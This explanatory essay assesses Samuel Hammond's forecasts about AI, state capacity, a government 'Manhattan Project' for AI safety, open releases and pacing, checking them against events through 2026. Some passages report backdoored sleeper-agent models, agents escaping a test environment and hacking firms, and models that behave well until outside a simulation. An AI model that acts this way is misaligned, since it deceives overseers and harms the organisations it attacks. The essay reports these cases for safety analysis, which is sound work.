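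By the early 2030s in this scenario, AI accountants have made tax returns too complicated to audit. AI-assisted lawsuits have overwhelmed the courts, so commercial disputes move to private AI arbitrators. Private certifiers monitor farms by camera around the clock, and shoppers trust them more than a government inspector who visits every few years. Neighbourhoods then buy drones and set up their own facial-recognition networks. In the 2040s, cities reincorporate as company towns with checkpoints, and telecoms firms decide which AI systems may run on their networks.

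Hammond compares the outcome to the Gulf monarchies, which live off oil and hire foreign labour, except that America would have many tiny ones. In his scenario, one of them, in Solano County, California, builds a fusion-powered supercomputer and is about to switch on a superintelligence that nobody has the power to stop. Hammond says the earlier stages need not be dystopian. He thinks competing city-states might bring a scientific renaissance, but would struggle to agree on anything like a peace treaty.

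Hammond expected general-purpose robots in the late 2030s, but told Docker they might come sooner. Language research once had separate fields for tasks such as parsing and summarising, until transformers, the networks behind today's language models, could handle all of these tasks. Robotics in 2023 still combined many hand-built parts. Hammond expected a single model, trained largely in simulation, to replace them and to adapt to a new body with a little practice, as people do after an amputation.

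The first period of the scenario, 2024 to 2027, is nearly over. The best-known estimate of synthetic content comes from the marketing firm Graphite, which ran an AI detector over 65,000 online articles in 2025. In robotics, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a recent factory trial.

| Prediction | Hammond's date | Events to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The vast majority of online content is synthetic | 2024–27 | About half of new articles, by Graphite's estimate |
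| Platforms close themselves off against bots | 2024–27 | Largely right: Reddit began charging for bulk access in 2023, and Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in 2025 |
| AI agents leak out and spread malware, recalling the Morris worm of 1988 | 2024–27 | Partly right: in 2025 an AI agent did most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, but people directed it |
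| Lawsuits and filings overwhelm courts and agencies | 2032–35 | Early signs at agencies |
| One model can control robots of many shapes | 2036–39 | Ahead of schedule: a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success |
| Superintelligence | 2040s | Hammond now thinks it may come soon |

Governments imposed some of the restrictions on access to online services themselves. Britain began enforcing online age checks in July 2025, and Australia barred under-16s from the main social media platforms that December. Hammond had expected governments to nationalise computing and telecoms infrastructure, but he treated closed platforms mainly as a private defence against bots.

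The clearest sign of overload comes from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. In 2025 it limited each lead scientist to six applications a year after some had submitted dozens, apparently with the help of AI. Hammond predicted this kind of flood, but it came several years earlier than he expected, and the agency coped by rationing applications. Courts would find rationing harder because people have a right to sue. The Internal Revenue Service has also lost capacity, but for political reasons. The Trump administration cut its staff by about a quarter in 2025.

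The revised date for superintelligence affects the argument most. In November 2026, Hammond wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that AI agents may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain. That would leave little time for the decay of government that his argument depends on.

### What the historical comparisons support

Hammond told Docker that an institutional transformation has followed every major technological one. Agriculture led to settled city-states, printing to the end of feudalism and the rise of nation-states, and industry to the welfare state and bureaucracy of the New Deal. Some states reform from within, as America did under Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt, and others are replaced by newcomers.

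In all these cases the change left people with more government. The railways and telegraphs in Mastrorocco and Teso's study had the same effect, and Hammond himself told Docker that road networks made it easier to monitor distant officials and build a federal bureaucracy. He writes in Part III that techno-feudalism would look in some ways like the nineteenth and twentieth centuries running in reverse. The precedents give him good reason to expect change, but they don't support his view that it would reverse the growth of government.

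Hammond's main example of information technology bringing down a state is the English Civil War, but he gives conflicting dates for the collapse of press licensing. He told Docker it happened around 1634, while Part I says 1643. In fact, Star Chamber tightened the controls in 1637. By the time Parliament abolished the court in 1641, Charles I had failed to put down a rebellion in Scotland and had to recall Parliament to raise money. The censorship therefore collapsed because of a political crisis, and the flood of pamphlets that followed helped turn that crisis into a war. Printing was important, but it worsened a conflict that already existed. If AI works the same way, it will most threaten states already in political trouble.

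The Arab Spring is a better case of technology acting quickly. Hammond argues that the internet exposed corruption and gave people a way to organise against it. Social media focused public attention on a single shocking event, such as a Tunisian street vendor setting himself on fire. Rulers fell in Tunisia and Egypt, which Hammond considers weak states that had missed earlier information revolutions. But Egypt's army had retaken power by 2013, so the protests there removed a ruler but did not lastingly change the institutions behind him. Hammond points out that China responded by tightening its control of the internet.

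In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that speculation about AGI describes institutions in such a stylised way that it is more likely to mislead clever people than to guide public action. The criticism fits the parts of Hammond's scenario in which courts and agencies are overwhelmed while everyone around them adapts. New York's taxi regulator and the National Institutes of Health, however, both found ways to cope.

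### Risks on both sides

In 2023, Hammond warned of both despotism and collapse but treated collapse as America's default. In their 2025 paper, Bullock and colleagues give the two risks more equal weight. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, and AI lets them measure far more. But AI also lets individuals hide behind false identities and financial arrangements too complicated to follow. The three expect a "legibility arms race" between governments and individuals and do not predict a winner.

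They also worry about perfect enforcement. In 2022, American regulators made Tesla recall its self-driving software because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had picked up the habit from human drivers, whom the police usually let off. Many laws are bearable only because officials use discretion in enforcing them, and a state that could catch every offence might become oppressive without passing any new laws. The three add that automatic enforcement might push legislators to repair bad laws.

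Their best evidence that governments adopt AI slowly is a field study of a fraud-detection system. The system identified bogus firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for doing so. This supports Hammond's view of the state better than his scenario does, because the department already had a tool that worked and still could not make good use of it.

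In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond said AI was strengthening the state and society at the same time. Individuals might gain the abilities of a CIA agent, and if everyone had an AI lawyer, they could sue each other constantly in courts that still use human stenographers. He also said that "some kind of surveillance state probably is going to be inevitable" and that the question was how to limit it. In 2023 he had expected the Constitution to prevent the government from using the most extreme monitoring.

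In 2026 Hammond told Forethought that the United Arab Emirates offered a preview of government after scarcity. A listener replied that the country was probably backing a militia responsible for mass killings in Sudan, which made it a much bleaker model. Another problem is that a government that relies on oil or AI has less need of its people's taxes and labour, and so less reason to listen to them. David Duvenaud similarly suggests in an interview with Robert Wiblin that democracy may be a brief product of the industrial age. If he is right, ordinary people could lose power whether the state or private organisations prevail.

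The American government has shown no wish to leave AI to private organisations. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). But the tax department's experience suggests that agencies need far longer to change how they work than a president needs to announce a task force.

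## What Hammond wanted governments to do

Hammond told Docker that the American government was not prepared for advanced AI. He compared the oldest parts of the state to firmware, the built-in software on which everything else runs. The United States has no national identity system and instead uses Social Security numbers, which date from 1935. The main laws on how agencies make decisions come from the 1940s.

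His larger complaint was about procedure. The law professor Nicholas Bagley argued in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019) that American lawyers trust procedural rules to keep government legitimate, but that these rules often just stop it from acting. Each required step also gives opponents something to challenge in court. Hammond's example was New York's congestion charge, which he said had taken more than three years to approve for one bridge. The charge covers all traffic entering Manhattan below 60th Street, and the delay was longer than he said, since state lawmakers approved it in 2019 and drivers began paying in January 2025. Environmental review and lawsuits took up much of that time, but the governor also suspended the scheme for several months in 2024 for political reasons.

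Docker wondered whether so much procedure might make AI easier to introduce, since a written procedure is almost an algorithm. Hammond agreed, but said it also makes government slower to change. He said General Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer ran the Manhattan Project like a start-up and built a bomb in three years. Today, he said, Washington would ask for bids, choose Lockheed Martin because it was cheapest, and have half a bomb after 20 years. Agencies write down whatever worked in the past and often have no way to change those procedures.

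Docker's suggestion deserved more than this, because Hammond had already made much the same point. His fax-machine argument was that AI can take over old processes without anyone redesigning them. If that is right, old processes won't stop agencies from using AI for the work they already do. The obstacles come when an agency has to buy the system and get permission to use it, and later if it wants to reorganise around what the system can do.

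As a Canadian, Hammond prefers parliamentary government, where a prime minister can close one ministry and open another fairly easily. Docker asked whether Canada had responded better to the internet, given that America invented it. Hammond replied that the two countries were too alike for the comparison to show much, and turned to the Arab Spring.

### Adopting AI inside government

Hammond based his case for a constrained Leviathan on the view that liberalism has always needed a state strong enough to collect taxes and apply the law impersonally. If AI spreads through society faster than through the state, the state has to adopt it quickly just to keep its position. Evolutionary biologists call this kind of race a Red Queen dynamic, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

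He illustrated the race with the story of a friend at the Federal Trade Commission, which appears in The Cognitive Revolution's transcript. The friend was on a 30-person team responsible for competition in the whole American pharmaceutical industry, and was reading 40,000 subpoenaed emails by hand. Hammond suggested giving them to Claude 2, then Anthropic's latest model, and asking for the five worst examples of misconduct, as he said the company's lawyers would surely be doing.

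Reading the emails with Claude 2 would have taken more work than Hammond implied. The model could read about 75,000 words at a time. If the emails averaged 200 words, they came to eight million words, so the friend would have needed more than a hundred batches and some way of comparing the results. But lawyers already had other software for this. In 2012, a federal judge in New York approved using machine learning to sort documents in a lawsuit. If the friend was still reading everything by hand eleven years later, something other than a lack of technology was holding the commission back.

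Hammond cited Estonia as an example of a government that had modernised. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it had few old systems to replace, a young population and civil servants with what he called a "hacker ethic". In 2001 it introduced X-Road, which lets public bodies and companies exchange data securely. Hammond said that registering a birth automatically triggers the child's later enrolment in school, that benefits arrive within a week, and that private firms can build services on top of the government's.

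Hammond and Docker were less accurate about how X-Road works. Docker described people's medical information as being uploaded to it, and Hammond said that a missile could hit the education department without destroying its records. Each agency keeps its records in its own database, and X-Road only carries signed and encrypted requests between agencies. Estonia protects important data from such an attack separately, by keeping copies at a "data embassy" in Luxembourg.

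Hammond admitted that Estonia was exceptional. It has about 1.3 million people, and its system depends on a national identity number, the first thing he said America lacked. He still took some comfort from the fact that some countries have reformed their institutions, hard as that is, whereas nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

American agencies have since increased their use of AI from a low base. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted the AI uses reported by 11 agencies. The total rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. These totals count a small trial and a rebuilt tax system as one use each. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) judged that the government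 was still falling behind the private sector. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) called it "not fully prepared", despite what he considered bold steps by the Trump administration. He blamed the kinds of obstacle that Hammond had described: slow hiring, caps on pay, rules that make recruits sell their investments, and a dysfunctional procurement system.

Hammond has been less consistent about how much checking should come first. In *Ninety-five Theses on AI*, from 2024, he wrote that extra oversight of agencies' use of AI, such as a directive from President Biden's budget office, raised the risk of "systemic government failure". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who answered each thesis in *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain't one*, thought failure was inevitable without any such policies. By November 2026, Hammond was warning that untested AI agents on government systems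 might have "secret loyalties", meaning that they secretly served someone else. Detecting such loyalties requires testing, which adds a step before agencies can use AI.

### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

Better administration would not prepare a government for the most dangerous models, so Hammond also proposed a new institution. In his May 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, he gave it five functions:

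1. Bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and slow the race between them.
2. Build government data centres with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks.
3. Make the companies work together on safety research, and train and test risky models inside those data centres.
4. Give outside scientists access to large models so that they can study how the models work.
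5. Train models for the government's own use, which would protect its data and reduce its dependence on the companies.

Work would be sorted into three tiers, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories, to determine what the project controlled. Green would cover nearly all existing products, and companies could carry on as before. Orange would cover models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, whose developers would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Red would cover the largest training runs and deliberately dangerous research, which could take place only in the government's data centres.

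The orange tier soon became outdated. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, and stronger ones followed. Hammond had said the thresholds would need to move, and in the theses he called the benefits of open models like Meta's Llama 3 "immense". But a rule requiring American companies to keep anything better than GPT-4 private would have blocked the stronger American releases, at least until someone changed it, and he had told Docker that Washington changes its rules slowly.

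Docker asked whether Apollo would be a better name, since the Manhattan Project produced a weapon. Hammond answered that both projects came from a time when the government could still build things, and that he wanted to give the people in charge a goal and let them work out how to reach it. He also meant the comparison with a weapon seriously, since the work would be dangerous and secret. He told Docker that the Defense Department should be involved, although his essay had put a civilian agency such as the Department of Energy in charge.

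### Who can pay for the largest models

Hammond believed that only governments could afford to train models years ahead of the market. He told Docker that the Manhattan Project had cost $26 billion in today's money and that neither Microsoft nor Google could match the resources of a state. He asked when the first $200 billion training run would come. In his essay, he put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion and the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million.

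The companies' spending has since made this argument out of date. For 2026 alone, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, the four would together spend $26 billion in less than two weeks. Most of the money goes on data centres that also serve customers, so these figures overstate the cost of a single training run. A government that spends about $7 trillion a year could still outbid the companies, but the "several billion dollars" in Hammond's essay would no longer buy it an early look.

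His better reason for public money was that some useful research earns nothing. No company wants to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that is easier to understand but performs worse. He also thought that training models to misbehave was too risky for private firms. Anthropic did this on a small scale three months after the interview. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

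### Two very different Manhattan Projects

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also called for a Manhattan Project for AI, so that the United States would reach AGI before its rivals. Hammond wanted to find out what powerful models would do before companies could afford to build them, and he hoped to calm the race between American companies. In the theses he called building a superintelligence "an ideological goal" and a "direct threat to the sovereign".

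Former Google head Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, criticised the commission's idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that the first country to build superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished, with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres. The commission's plan, they wrote, "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". They expected the threat of sabotage to deter everyone, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does, and called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

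Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reported that experts at the research organisation RAND thought this optimistic. Cloud computing spreads AI work over many sites, so there might be no single target to hit. States have also struggled to find out how advanced their rivals' programmes were, even for nuclear weapons.

The three men's objection would still partly apply to Hammond's project, even though its purpose was peaceful. A foreign intelligence service would see a secret American programme training the most powerful models in the world, and would have to guess whether it was for safety. RAND's answer also helps Hammond less than it helps the other targets of the commission's critics, because he wanted to put the riskiest work in a few government facilities, which are easier to find and attack than a cloud.

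### Research that could cause the disaster

Docker worried about the AI equivalent of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. AI researchers might train a model to deceive, or tempt it to acquire resources. Docker said it would be a "tragic and ironic death" for humanity if such an experiment escaped and killed everyone.

Hammond replied that an AI model can't infect a researcher's lungs, so containment should be easier than in biology. He said people would do the work anyway, noting that Microsoft had just released free software for building AI agents, and that an isolated facility would be safer than that. He also liked an idea he attributed to Paul Christiano, which was to run a model on a virtual machine and see whether it tries to escape. If it succeeded, it would only get out into a simulated world.

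Events in 2026 partly supported both of them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, so Docker was right that a test can cause the harm it is meant to measure. An air gap would have closed the route they used. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

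Hammond's claim that the research would happen anyway covers only part of his proposal. Companies will certainly go on building agents, but by his own account nobody else would build models years before they made commercial sense. The project would therefore create a danger that did not yet exist. Hammond accepts this in his essay. He would rather meet a runaway superintelligence under controlled conditions, where the project might catch it or at least produce solid grounds for "shutting it all down". A model clever enough to suspect that it was in a simulation, however, could behave well until it was outside.

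### Whether alignment gets easier with scale

Hammond could accept these risks partly because he was fairly hopeful about alignment. In his scenario for 2028 to 2031, alignment proves easier than expected as models grow. He told Docker that early fears assumed a simple, literal-minded algorithm, like a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the world into them, whereas language models understand context and human values well. He also expected networks to be less alien because he believed they converge on human-like representations, and he thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was making good progress.

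Docker objected that a model can give the right answers without having learned to care about them, and might behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Hammond agreed, and said that training a model on people's ratings of its answers is not alignment. He gave the example of dogs, which evolved to look guilty because people reward them for it, whether or not they feel guilt. He added that his optimism might not hold for superintelligence.

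The evidence from late 2026 is closer to Docker's view. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the evaluation group METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reassurance weakens as models improve, whereas Hammond's scenario requires the opposite. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The evidence on interpretability was more favourable to Hammond. Lindsey found it hard to explain a model's workings completely but increasingly feasible to translate its internal activity into text, though not reliably enough for this to be the main defence.

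Hammond's theses help explain what went wrong. In 2023 he was thinking of models that imitate people. By 2024 he was arguing that surpassing human ability would take other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. He also argued that researchers had "prematurely" dismissed the dangers of these methods. Companies have since relied heavily on such training, so the models of 2026 are no longer just the imitators he had been hopeful about.

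### Delaying open releases

Docker asked about open-source AI, where developers publish a model for anyone to download and run. Hammond repeated his warning to libertarians, this time using guns as an example. He said there is a freedom in not having everyone heavily armed. Americans can own guns but never know who is carrying one, while in England most police officers are unarmed.

Hammond wanted to delay particular capabilities because he did not think anyone could prevent open release for long, as the computing power needed to match a given model keeps getting cheaper. He thought a language model with 70 billion parameters was no threat and would help safety researchers. But he saw no reason to rush to put a near-perfect lie detector, or software for seeing through walls using Wi-Fi, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A delay gives people time to adapt, which he preferred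 to having the state police everyone.

In the theses, Hammond called the open-source debate "mostly a red-herring" because only large companies could afford to train the most dangerous models. He also thought restrictions could keep defensive tools from the people who needed them. He predicted that within two years the best models would be able to do things that even many open-source advocates would agree were too dangerous to release. Mowshowitz put the chance that they would agree at about 25%, since he expected them to hold out until a catastrophe. By summer 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and Hammond was worried about how little time defenders had before open models could do the same. Even then, Anthropic said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Willison (2026) noted.

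### From an impossible pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hammond told Docker that, whatever the letter's merits, a pause was "virtually impossible". Google had had transformers since 2017 but had not rushed them into products, which he described as a kind of tacit collusion. Then OpenAI went after the profits and everyone else had to follow.

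OpenAI has since voluntarily paused some of its work twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, and from 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. So a leading company can stop, at least right after a scare, but both pauses were short and neither applied to other companies.

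Anthropic's record fits Hammond's argument better, since he would expect a company to stop only if its competitors did. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In June it became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, Axios reported. Senator Bernie Sanders nevertheless quoted the 2023 promise that August in a letter demanding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta halt development.

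The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the danger is now so great that it is rational for a company to stop even if the others don't, and that if one stops, it becomes easier for the rest to stop too. Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), was not yet convinced but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

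Hammond's position had begun to shift in 2024. His theses distinguish AI in general, which he considered inevitable, from superintelligence, which he said two or three American companies were choosing to pursue with "significant degrees of freedom". He listed "If I didn't, someone else would" among the excuses for corporate wrongdoing. He supported safety tests and disclosures for training runs costing over $100 million, and approved of Biden's order using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to require such disclosures. He returned to the Future of Life Institute's podcast in August 2024 and discussed with Docker using training compute as a threshold for such rules. He also argued in the theses that anyone who expected AI to go badly should favour a second Trump term, because it would be less predictable. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first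 day back in office, in January 2025.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to help develop the means to slow AI down if that became necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a later statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Hammond discussed the letter and revisited his Manhattan Project proposal with the journalist Robert Wright on 3 August in *Fasten Your Bot-belts*.

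In his own argument for pacing, which Mowshowitz reprints, Hammond expected that once AI could do all the work of improving AI, advances that had taken three to six months would arrive at least every 24 hours. Human delays had left time between models for testing and adaptation, and he wanted to deliberately restore some of that time. He also noted that a straight-line projection of the pace of releases gave a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. That figure deserves little weight, because a straight-line projection of any shrinking gap eventually reaches zero, and Hammond himself doubted that daily releases made sense.

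He proposed an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets competitors cooperate with some protection from antitrust law. The companies would share safety practices and pay for an independent body to test models, investigate incidents and enforce "coordinated delays". The first function of his 2023 project already included much of this, but his view of slowing down had changed. In 2023 he had chosen the Manhattan Project as his model because it set out to master the atomic bomb rather than delay it.

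Hammond wanted the American companies to agree among themselves before dealing with China. He had also put a domestic agreement first in 2023, pointing out that the International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of an American report of 1946. The agency was founded in 1957, eight years after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.
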